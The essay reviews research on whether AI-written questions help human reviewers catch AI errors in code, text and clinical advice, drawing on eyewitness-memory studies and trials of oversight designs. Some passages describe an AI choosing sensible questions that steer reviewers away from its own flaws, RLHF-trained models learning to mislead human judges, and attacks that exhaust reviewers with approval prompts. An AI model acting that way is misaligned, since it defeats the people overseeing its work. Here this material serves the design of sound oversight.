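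A trial would need to be bigger than the existing ones to answer this. If reviewers normally find half of the planted faults, an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60% requires about 390 opportunities to find a fault in each group. At four faults per program, that is almost 100 reviews per group, around four times as many as Tufano and colleagues had. The trial would need even more reviews if some reviewers are much better than others. The researchers should also plant some faults that the AI's comments don't mention, because reviewers with a list seem to miss those.

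### Quizzing the author before a merge

Some programmers have started asking the code's author the questions instead. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on "cognitive debt", the gap between how well a team understands its software and how well it needs to. The sources are mostly articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. One remedy proposed in these sources is the comprehension gate, a rule that developers must show they understand AI-written code before they can merge it into the shared code.

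Practitioners described several versions:

- At least one person must fully understand each AI-written change before it goes live.
- The author must be able to explain how the code normally works, how it can fail, and why they chose this approach.
- An AI agent quizzes the developer about the new code and blocks it until the developer can explain it.

Another suggestion was to check every three months whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file that an AI helped to write.

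These are accounts of what people do or recommend. Tavantzis and colleagues did not measure whether the gates improved anyone's understanding or reduced bugs, and they chose not to count how common each practice was. Some of their sources came from companies or vendors, though they screened out pages that were mainly promotional.

A person can also understand code without noticing what is wrong with it. Asked in a quiz what `download_invoice` does, the function's author can correctly reply that it checks the login, finds the invoice and turns it into a PDF. The author passes even though any customer can download other people's invoices. A quiz based only on the code will tend to cover what is in it. Catching this bug would take a question about how the function could fail or what it must never allow.

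### What a quiz would have to repair

Several experiments have measured how much understanding people lose when an AI writes their code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third task without doing it. The researchers then put faults into the participant's two pieces of code and a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. They didn't mention this part in advance, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

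| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants took about 25 minutes on average to write the code alone and 15 with the chatbot. Saving ten minutes may be worth losing 30 seconds and missing some faults when the code is a single small function. The losses could be greater for a large system that people have to maintain for years, but the experiment did not test one.

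Judging by these figures, a quiz for authors could improve fault-finding only to a limited extent. If it helped them understand AI-written code as well as code they wrote themselves, they would find 8.5 percentage points more of the faults. People find 21.6 points more of the faults in their own code than in unseen code, and a colleague who reviews a pull request is usually reading unseen code. Questions for the reviewer might therefore help more than questions for the author.

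Even the 8.5 points may be an overestimate for real bugs. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering what they had written, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps when someone has tampered with code that used to work, but if the author forgot the ownership check in the first place, the function will look just as they remember it.

People do not always know what they have missed. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating for code they had written alone and code they had written with AI. Many of them would probably pass a gate that consisted only of the question "Do you understand this change?"

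Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built more accurate pages in less time, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

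The test shows that an automatic quiz is feasible. Software selected parts of each student's code and used a language model to help write multiple-choice questions about them. Two people who tried a set of questions without seeing the code scored 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording didn't give the answers away.

The choice of questions also matters. The agent's users were worse at recalling what was in their code and explaining what parts of it were for, but not clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if a given piece of code changed. Prediction is closer to what a reviewer does when looking for a bug, so a quiz about which functions exist might penalise people for gaps that hardly affect their reviewing.

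Among the agent's users, the seven who accepted its edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them automatically. The seven had also scored higher on a test of programming knowledge at the start, so their reviewing habits may not explain the difference. They still scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot.

Professionals can lose track of AI-written code too. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that processed spreadsheets. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. They had mainly checked that the resulting spreadsheet looked right. Four people are too few to estimate how common this is, but they lost track even though it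 was a single script they had just watched the agent write.

Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. A study of 21 people found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. In a third study, of 15 people, an AI assistant improved performance without improving understanding, but people who checked its work often understood the code better.

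None of these experiments tested whether a quiz undoes the harm. Balepur and colleagues quizzed everyone before asking them to extend their web pages, so they had no unquizzed group for comparison. The most encouraging evidence comes from memory research that Oertel and colleagues cite. In three experiments with 172 people each, relying on an outside aid improved immediate performance but made people do worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test beforehand, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. If the same is true of code, much of the benefit of a comprehension check might come before anyone answers a question, because developers who expect one would read the AI's code more carefully.

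## Can the questions themselves mislead the reviewer?

Developers who expect a quiz on AI-written code will probably concentrate on what they think the quiz will cover. By asking questions, an assistant can similarly influence what a reviewer looks at and takes for granted, even if it claims nothing outright.

Courts have rules about this. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, describe a leading question as one whose form or content suggests the desired answer to a witness. That is one of four ways in which a question could mislead the editor or the programmer from the earlier examples:

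| What the question does | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposes something false | "Is the ownership check fast enough for customers with thousands of invoices?" | The programmer assumes that the function checks who owns an invoice |
| Signals the expected answer | "Is there any reason to doubt a figure taken straight from the abstract?" | The editor answers "no" and prints the false sentence |
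| Draws attention away from what it leaves out | "How many patients took part, and for how long?" | The editor looks up both numbers and never finds out what the trial counted |
| Raises doubt about a correct output | "Could the trial have missed some deaths?", asked about a true sentence | The editor rejects the sentence without good reason |

The first three lead to overreliance when the AI is wrong, and the last leads to underreliance when it is right.

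### A false detail inside a question

A presupposition is something that has to be true for a question to make sense. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested the effect of false presuppositions. She showed 150 students a three-minute film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. Fifty of them then answered questions that presupposed things that weren't in the film, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. Another 50 answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and the rest answered neither kind. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions.

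When asked about things that weren't in the film, students who had heard the false presuppositions said "yes" 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those who had earlier answered the direct questions and 8.4% for those who had answered neither. Presupposing something, such as the bus, therefore had more effect than asking about it directly, though even the direct questions may have had some effect.

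A number in a question can also act as an anchor. In another of Loftus's experiments, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then answered a question about the leader of "the four demonstrators", and half about the leader of "the twelve". A week later, the first group remembered an average of 6.4 demonstrators and the second 8.9.

A question that contains correct information can help people for much the same reason that one with false information harms them. When a film did contain a stop sign, 53% of the students who had earlier been asked a question mentioning it reported seeing it, compared with 35% of the others.

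Loftus and Palmer's experiments on wording are more famous, but their evidence is weaker. They showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Average estimates ranged from 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" to 31.8 for "contacted". Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds between 20 and 40 miles per hour, and the average estimates for those differed by less than four miles per hour, so the verb affected the estimates more than the cars' actual speed did.

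In their second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one crash, which showed no broken glass. A week later, 32% of those who had heard "smashed" in a question about speed said they had seen broken glass, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed.

Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, could not reproduce the effect of wording on speed estimates with 1,204 people, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They list three earlier studies that also failed to reproduce it. Their own study was online, used a single nine-second video, and did not test memory for broken glass. A large international replication is in preparation. Zwaan writes in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so,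 some of them may have combined a real sound with a suggestive word.

The broader finding that false information can distort what people report has held up better. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2025) repeated a 1978 experiment by Loftus and others and found a robust effect, but they attribute part of it to demand effects, meaning that some people give the answer they think the researcher wants. That is not very reassuring for oversight, because faulty code is approved whether a question misled the reviewer or the reviewer only went along with it.

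A designer has more reason to worry about an assistant that refers to a nonexistent check than about one that uses a slightly loaded verb.

### When a chatbot asks

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to AI in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four equal groups. One group got no questions. The other three got 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

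The three groups got the same questions in different ways. One filled in an online survey, another answered a scripted chatbot, and the third answered a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to agree with false answers and add detail to them. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later. The table shows how often people gave a false "yes" on the five critical points.

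| | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, the misleading questions alone roughly doubled the rate, with no detectable difference between a survey and a scripted chatbot. The rate rose further with GPT-4, but that chatbot also confirmed false answers, so the further rise is not evidence about questions alone. When one participant wrongly agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left the car, the chatbot told them the answer was correct and explained why it mattered. When another wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

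An assistant would work the same way if it asked the programmer who can get an invoice, and then said "correct" when the programmer answered "anyone who has logged in". That verdict can undo the benefit of having asked an open question.

The effect of the questions alone may also be smaller than it first appears. In the second test, a week later, the group that got no questions made almost twice as many false reports as in the first, which narrowed the gap with the survey and scripted groups to about eight or nine points. Chan and colleagues think people mixed up where their information came from. The first memory test may have contributed, because it asked everyone about the false details. Loftus's students also made more false reports after direct questions.

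*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same team, tested false statements in conversation instead of misleading questions. In the study, 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and either could be honest or misleading. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary. People who talked to the misleading chatbot also remembered the fewest true points, according to a news article about the study, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026).

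Questions from a machine can also help memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask witnesses simple, mostly fixed questions ten minutes after a mock event. A week later, these witnesses recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 38 for witnesses who had answered no early questions, and they did not make significantly more errors.

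### Witnesses can't look again

All of these witnesses had to rely on memory, whereas a programmer can reread the code. In *The history of an idea*, a review of 50 years of research, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) note that people accept false information more readily when it comes long after the event, perhaps because they are less able to notice the discrepancy. They also accept it more readily when an interviewer repeats it. A reviewer with a four-line function on the screen should quickly notice that it has no ownership check.

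That protection is weaker with a large pull request, where the programmer may assume the check is in another file, and it also depends on people looking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people accepted conclusions that the text in front of them disproved. Software could help by linking each question to the line or passage it refers to. A question about "the ownership check" would then have nothing to link to, and the programmer would see that the link was missing.

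### Doubt without a good reason

Some of the generated questions mentioned haemoglobin levels that were not in the back-pain patients' data. Fischer and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, irrelevant or incorrect questions could mislead people. A clinician who reads such a question might assume that a blood test was done, or hesitate over a sound recommendation because of a missing result.

Fischer and colleagues suggest giving the language model relevant documents to draw on. More directly, software could compare every measurement named in a question with the patient's record and hold back any question that names a missing one. But this would also block useful questions about tests that nobody has ordered, unless the assistant labelled the information as missing.

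Such a filter would not catch a question that names a real fact but exaggerates its importance. One of the prototype's fixed questions is about when and where the patient had an earlier back operation, and it includes the claim that previous surgery makes another operation 15 to 25% less effective. The clinicians who saw it pointed out that an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. A specialist knows this, but a beginner might decide against surgery that would have worked.

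The witness experiments counted the false details that people accepted, not the correct advice they rejected, so none of them measured this kind of harm. The closest evidence is the exploratory finding from the GPT-4 trial that people with research questions moved less towards the model's right answers.

### What the list leaves out

A missing question is harder to catch than a false statement because the reviewer has nothing to check against the code. Suppose the assistant asks the programmer five sensible questions about `download_invoice`, on topics such as the login, the PDF and the error message, but none about who owns the invoice. All five have reassuring answers, and nothing on the screen is false. To notice the gap, the programmer would have to compare the list with a complete one, and someone who could write a complete list would hardly need the assistant. The narrowing that Tufano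 and colleagues observed with lists of comments could make this worse.

Questions are most likely to mislead the reviewer when the system under review writes them. An AI that overlooked ownership when it wrote the code may also fail to ask about it, and one trying to get its code approved could choose accurate, sensible questions that avoid the weak point. A reviewer who checked each question separately would find nothing wrong.

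A simple model shows why shared errors matter so much. Call a question decisive if it would lead a reviewer to the fact that settles the item, and let m be the share of the AI's errors for which the list contains no decisive question. Then

b = m·b₀ + (1 − m)·b₁

where b is the error-catch rate, b₀ is the rate when the list lacks a decisive question, and b₁ is the rate when it has one. In an invented example, reviewers without questions catch 30% of errors, and a decisive question raises this to 70%. If the list lacks one for only 10% of the errors, reviewers catch 66%. If the question-writer shares the AI's blind spots and m is 70%, they catch 42%.

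That assumes a list without a decisive question does no harm. If it distracts reviewers so that b₀ drops from 30% to 15%, they catch about 32%, hardly more than with no questions. A question-writer with an m of 70% could still look excellent on average, because the AI got most items right and the questions about those can all be good.

Shared blind spots don't make failure certain, since GPT-4 wrote at least one helpful question about each of its own wrong answers. But those were two-choice problems, and GPT-4 could see both options, which gave it a strong hint about what to ask that it wouldn't get from a missing line of code.

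### Telling the model not to lead

One possible safeguard is to forbid leading questions in the prompt. Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, gave GPT-4 Turbo that instruction and had it interview computer-simulated children in suspected abuse cases. It asked an average of 17.7 questions per interview that experts advise against, compared with 6.8 for professionals who had received feedback on practice interviews. Many of the 17.7 were not leading, because the count also includes closed, repeated and overlong questions. The model also followed the simulated children off topic, for example into a discussion of cartoon penguins. Even so, its questions produced few false details.

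When the same researchers gave GPT-4 written excerpts from interviews and asked for just the next question, it did much better than psychologists. Its question offered the child a choice of answers, or was yes-or-no, 3.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the psychologists. This is encouraging, because a review assistant's task is closer to writing a single question about a fixed text than to holding a ten-minute conversation. But the result shows only that a model can word a question well, not that it will pick the right subject.

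Asking fewer questions may also help. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and answered questions from ChatGPT or an untrained adult. ChatGPT asked fewer questions, so it drew less false information in total, but it drew no less per question.

### Who should write the questions?

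If the danger is a shared blind spot, a different model could write the questions. It should see the code or the claim but not the first model's reasoning, which might lead it to the same mistake. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that different models may share blind spots too. The GPT-4 trial did not test this safeguard, but researchers could test it cheaply, without reviewers. They could collect items that one model got wrong, have several models write questions about them, and ask experts which lists contain a decisive question. That would give an estimate of m for each model.

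A fixed checklist avoids the problem in another way, because people write it before the AI has produced anything. A company that always asks who may see a customer's data doesn't depend on a model to generate that question. But a checklist covers only what its writers foresaw, and experienced reviewers may learn nothing from it. The six clinicians said that the prototype's fixed questions mostly concerned things they already considered or thought less important, though the questions could serve as reminders at the end of a long day. Dando and Adam found that mostly fixed, neutral questions can help witnesses remember, but their experiment did not involve checking an AI's work.

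Reviewers could also write down their own questions before seeing the assistant's, so that the assistant can't shape their first list. They can then learn from any differences between the two lists. This helps least when reviewers lack the knowledge to come up with the right questions, since an editor who knows nothing about trials won't think to ask what "halved" refers to. In the nearest test, Holmes and colleagues randomly assigned some people to describe the crash before answering the speed question. Describing it first made no difference, but the choice of verb had no overall effect either, so there was little for the description to protect against. People who wrote longer descriptions were less influenced by the verb, but that may be because they had watched more closely.

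None of these safeguards reveals whether questions are steering reviewers. An organisation can find out by planting errors in the questions as well as in the work. It could give some reviewers a question with a false presupposition, or a list with the decisive question removed, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who got no questions. It would have to do this in a drill, where nobody acts on the results, and tell the reviewers afterwards. Loftus and Chan asked witnesses questions with false presuppositions. The planted mistakes in the code-review and emissions experiments were in the material, not in any questions about it.

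Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake people have thought of. An organisation can partly make up for this by keeping the questions its reviewers received. When a customer reports a bug months later, it can check whether any of those questions would have led a reviewer to the bug.

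## When is a question worth the reviewer's time?

An organisation can plant errors in the outputs its reviewers check and measure how many more they catch when an assistant asks questions. But each question takes up reviewers' time and may lead them to doubt correct outputs.

### A rule for when to ask

Asking a question pays if

(1 − q) · Δb · M > q · Δa · W + T

As before, q is the share of items the AI gets right. Δb is how much the question raises the error-catch rate, and Δa is how much it lowers the reviewer's accuracy on items the AI gets right. M is the loss from a missed error, W is the loss from wrongly rejecting a correct output, and T is the value of the extra time the reviewer spends on each item.

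In a hypothetical example, the AI is right 90% of the time, and asking reviewers a question raises the share of errors they catch by 20 percentage points but lowers their accuracy on correct outputs by 3 points. Over 1,000 outputs, reviewers catch 20 more of the 100 errors but reject 27 more of the 900 correct outputs. Overall accuracy falls by 0.7 percentage points, but asking is still worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewers' time, if a missed error does more than 1.35 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

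The reviewer's time can cost more than the wrong rejections. Suppose the question takes two minutes per item, the reviewer costs $60 an hour, and a wrong rejection costs $20. For 1,000 items, the time costs $2,000 and the extra wrong rejections cost $540. Asking therefore pays only if the 20 extra errors caught would have cost more than $127 each. The table repeats the calculation for a less accurate AI and a more accurate one.

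| AI's accuracy | Extra errors caught, per 1,000 items | Extra correct outputs rejected | Asking pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 18 | $30 |
| 90% | 20 | 27 | $127 |
| 99% | 2 | 30 | $1,300 |

The hole in the invoice code could easily cost more than $1,300, so a question about who can see customers' data may be worth asking even when the AI is almost always right.

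An organisation can therefore save its questions for items the AI probably got wrong or items where a mistake would have serious consequences. The doubtful sentences that Jain and colleagues sent to people are similar to the case in the top row of the table. But selecting items by the AI's confidence misses the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so items where a mistake would have serious consequences need a question however confident the AI is.

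Δb and Δa also depend on whether the question accompanies a verdict or replaces it. In the trial with GPT-4's specialist answers, adding questions to a verdict had no detectable effect on error-catching. If Δb really is zero, asking is never worth the reviewer's time, however serious a missed error is.

Replacing an AI's verdict with a question involves larger gains and losses. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people without AI were about 16 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw its verdict and reasoning, but about 15 points less accurate when it was right. If a question helped no more than having no AI, replacing the verdict on those doubtful sentences would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, without counting the reviewer's time. If the AI were right 90% of the time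 and accuracy changed by the same amounts, a missed error would have to do about eight times as much harm. A question that helped more than having no AI would lower both thresholds.

### What six spine specialists thought

The six spine specialists Fischer and colleagues interviewed about the back-pain prototype generally didn't think its questions would help them much in reflecting on their decisions, because they found most of the questions redundant or unimportant.

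They did see uses for the questions beyond reminding a tired clinician to check something. A question could start a conversation with the patient or bring up an alternative to the treatment with the best predicted outcome. It could also show beginners how the tool works, so they don't simply follow it.

From the interviews, Fischer and colleagues drew five conditions for a good question:

1. It fits the context.
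2. It concerns something outside the clinician's standard reasoning.
3. The clinician can answer it and act on the answer.
4. It comes at the right time.
5. It doesn't demand too much.

The second condition largely determines Δb, because a question about something the reviewer would have checked anyway takes time and catches nothing extra. The condition also explains why a question can be worth asking one person and not another. In the code-review experiment, a single comment helped people find only the type of bug they rarely look for, which also supports this condition.

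These are six people's opinions, and the study did not measure how many errors the questions helped them catch. An expert who usually considers earlier operations may still occasionally forget to, and would probably call the question redundant in an interview.

Opinions about effort are a little easier to interpret. Reicherts and colleagues found that investors rated the assistant that commented on their reasoning as slightly more demanding than the one that recommended funds (57.0 against 52.5 on a standard workload scale). Sixteen of the 21 investors said they would use the first in real life, and 18 said they would use the second. These small differences could be due to chance, but they agree with the earlier finding that people tend to dislike designs that make them think.

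### What happens after fifty prompts?

People stop paying attention to prompts that appear constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives direct evidence of this from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

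Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. A permission prompt, which takes one click to answer, is also easier to dismiss than a question about what the code must never allow.

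The testers would also have added little as a second check. The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to those of the automatic check. The testers hadn't seen its decisions, so anchoring can't explain the overlap. Some commands were probably hard to recognise as dangerous.

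In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject more plans because plans are rarer and give them more to judge, though plans may also be wrong more often than commands. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

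Attackers could exploit this habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

If questions lose their effect with repetition, as prompts do, Δb falls as the AI asks more of them, and asking about everything can waste most of the effort. Suppose each question raises the reviewer's chance of catching an error in that item by 0.20 when the AI asks 20 a day, but by only 0.05 when it asks 80. If the AI is equally likely to be wrong on each item, the reviewer catches the same number of extra errors either way, but answering 80 questions takes four times as long.

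Deadlines also affect whether a question is worth asking. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people under the greatest time pressure followed a face-recognition system most and also benefited most from it. They weren't significantly more likely to accept its mistakes, but the system made so few that the experiment could have missed an increase. The pathologists' heavier reliance on an AI's figure during a countdown is more worrying. A rushed reviewer has less time to answer a question and, when the AI is right, gains more from being given its verdict, so an organisation that wants its questions answered has to schedule time for them.

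### Fitting the help to the person

The spine specialists reacted differently to the same questions, and Fischer and colleagues conclude that such systems should adapt to the individual. This requires a quick way to identify each person's needs.

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had participants play a game as doctors on a 20-minute shift, choosing a medicine for each alien patient by solving a logic puzzle. A simulated AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers added "probe questions", puzzles on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Probe questions therefore test a reviewer's reliance on the AI rather than give the reviewer a question to think about.

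In the first experiment, with 147 people, two probes were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the half that overrelied more. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve the prediction. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones. The 92% may be too high, because the researchers sorted people by how much they overrelied during the same ten minutes that contained the probes.

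The second experiment, with 526 people, adapted the help after two probes, about six minutes in. Among some participants, the software hid the AI's advice from overreliers whenever the AI was uncertain and always showed it to the rest. Other participants got the advice first on every puzzle. The table shows people's average scores minus the AI's, in percentage points.

| | Adapted help | Advice always first |
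|---|---|---|
| Overreliers | +3 | −3 |
| Everyone else | +5 | +9 |
| All participants | +4 | +4 |

The improvement for overreliers was statistically significant, but the difference in the second row was not. People who didn't overrely also took longer with the adapted help, about 51 seconds a puzzle instead of 44. They followed 41% of the AI's wrong suggestions with adapted help, compared with 18% for those who got a random mixture of help throughout. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that they switched to adapted help too early for this group to learn to check the AI's advice.

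Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward, to decide whom to help and how. They first had 142 people choose the better of two exercise programmes for fictional clients, randomly varying whether people got no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The program learned from these records which kind of help to give in each situation.

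Its reward for each decision was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person's current answer is right, d is 1 if the person later gets a related question right without AI, and λ sets how much that later success counts. With λ at 0, the program cares only about the current decision, and with λ at 1 only about learning.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy did better than always giving a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger one, people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking were right 77% of the time with this version, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Learning was much harder to improve. The version trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy version only among that group in the first experiment.

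Both studies gave the software an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. In the alien game, the AI was "uncertain" exactly when its suggestion was wrong. In the exercise task, the program was given information about whether the AI was right, and it learned to withhold help mostly when the AI was wrong, which no real system could do so reliably. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

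People can think about a hint, learn from it and still be misled by it, which matters for designers who want to replace verdicts with questions. In the larger experiment on the exercise task, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed the AI's errors more. None of the four kinds of help was a question, but each explanation named an advantage of one programme, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", so it pointed to an answer much as a leading question does.

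### Training a model to ask better questions

Developers could also use the decision rule to train the model that writes the questions. They would need items with known answers, including many that the AI got wrong. Training would then repeat four steps:

1. The model writes several different questions about one item.
2. Reviewers, assigned at random, each see one of the questions or none, and judge the item.
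3. Each judgment gets a score, which loses M for a missed error, W for a wrong rejection, and an amount for the time taken.
4. The model learns to write more questions like the ones that led to higher scores.

If the training items contain errors as often as real work does, the average difference between the scores with and without a question equals the left side of the rule minus the right side. If the share of errors differs, the developer can correct for this by weighting the scores.

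Similar training already exists with an AI in the reviewer's place. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trains a "questioner" that decides what to look up before another model writes an answer. During training, the software returns to one point in a recorded run, tries eight alternative questions there, and continues each run to the end. All eight runs share the same task, evidence and history, so the researchers can judge a question by its consequences instead of its wording. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor on simulated students, who attempt a problem before and after the tutor helps them. Another model checks whether the tutor gave away the solution.

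Simulated reviewers cost less than real ones, but they are a useful substitute only if verdicts mislead them in the same way they mislead people. That is doubtful, since Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models. Testing questions on real reviewers is expensive. An experimenter needs about 90 reviews with a question and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it raises the error-catch rate from 30% to 50%. A model can learn from noisier results by averaging over many questions, but it would probably still need thousands of human judgments.

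Ratings are much easier to collect. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) had experts rate reviewers' questions about research papers for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. They trained one model to predict such ratings and another to write questions that would score well. People judged the second model's questions more substantive than those of strong competitors. But this training rewards a question for looking thorough to an expert, whether or not it helps anyone find a flaw.

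Other training signals are even less closely tied to reviewers' accuracy. *PEARL* (2026) has a model score a tutor's conversations for qualities such as Socratic guidance and not leaking the answer. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) describes a tutor for children that is rewarded partly for using rhetorical questions, extreme language and other surface features associated with children's follow-up replies. In code review, that reward could favour a question like "Who could possibly get past such a secure login?" A programmer might find this question lively, but it also suggests that the code is safe.

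Rewarding a model for approval can make people worse at judging its work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. The training raised approval of the model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely made them more correct. People's error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A model rewarded for questions, rather than answers, that reviewers like could go wrong in a similar way. It might learn to ask "Does the function check the login?", which is quick to answer and makes the programmer feel thorough.

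High ratings can be uninformative even without deception. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving puzzles rated the AI's probabilities as clearer than its explanations, but neither improved accuracy more than the prediction alone did. Fischer and colleagues propose a questionnaire on whether a system helped people compare options or notice their own assumptions. It could be useful to designers, but as a reward it would have the same weakness as other ratings.

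Training on accuracy can also reward a model for hinting at the answer. If the model is usually right, its hints can raise reviewers' scores, but reviewers would then follow them when it is wrong. Developers could penalise questions that let people guess the verdict without seeing the item, much as the tutoring systems penalise leaked answers. They should also test the finished model on kinds of error absent from training.

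Nobody seems to have trained a question-writing model on whether its questions lead human reviewers to catch more of an AI's errors. It is also untested whether a model trained on one group of reviewers would help another, or whether its questions would still help after reviewers had seen hundreds of them.

### Do questions preserve skill?

The decision rule counts only the item under review, but the form of help may also affect how well people judge later items on their own. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Pay didn't depend on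 correct answers, and participants could skip problems.

| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened participants with a test before anyone had AI, and found a smaller but still significant drop in problems solved. Its difference in how often people skipped problems could be due to chance.

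The second experiment also asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly got answers from it later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have been more willing to work. The few who had AI but ignored it did best, solving 89%, which suggests that motivation explains at least some of the pattern.

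Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. As Liu and colleagues summarise it in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised performance in maths practice by 48% but lowered results by 17% in a later exam without AI. A version with more structured guidance partly reduced the harm. Liu and colleagues call it an open question whether a Socratic AI could help people without making them give up sooner, and they suspect that such designs would help only "at the margins" while people can get instant answers elsewhere.

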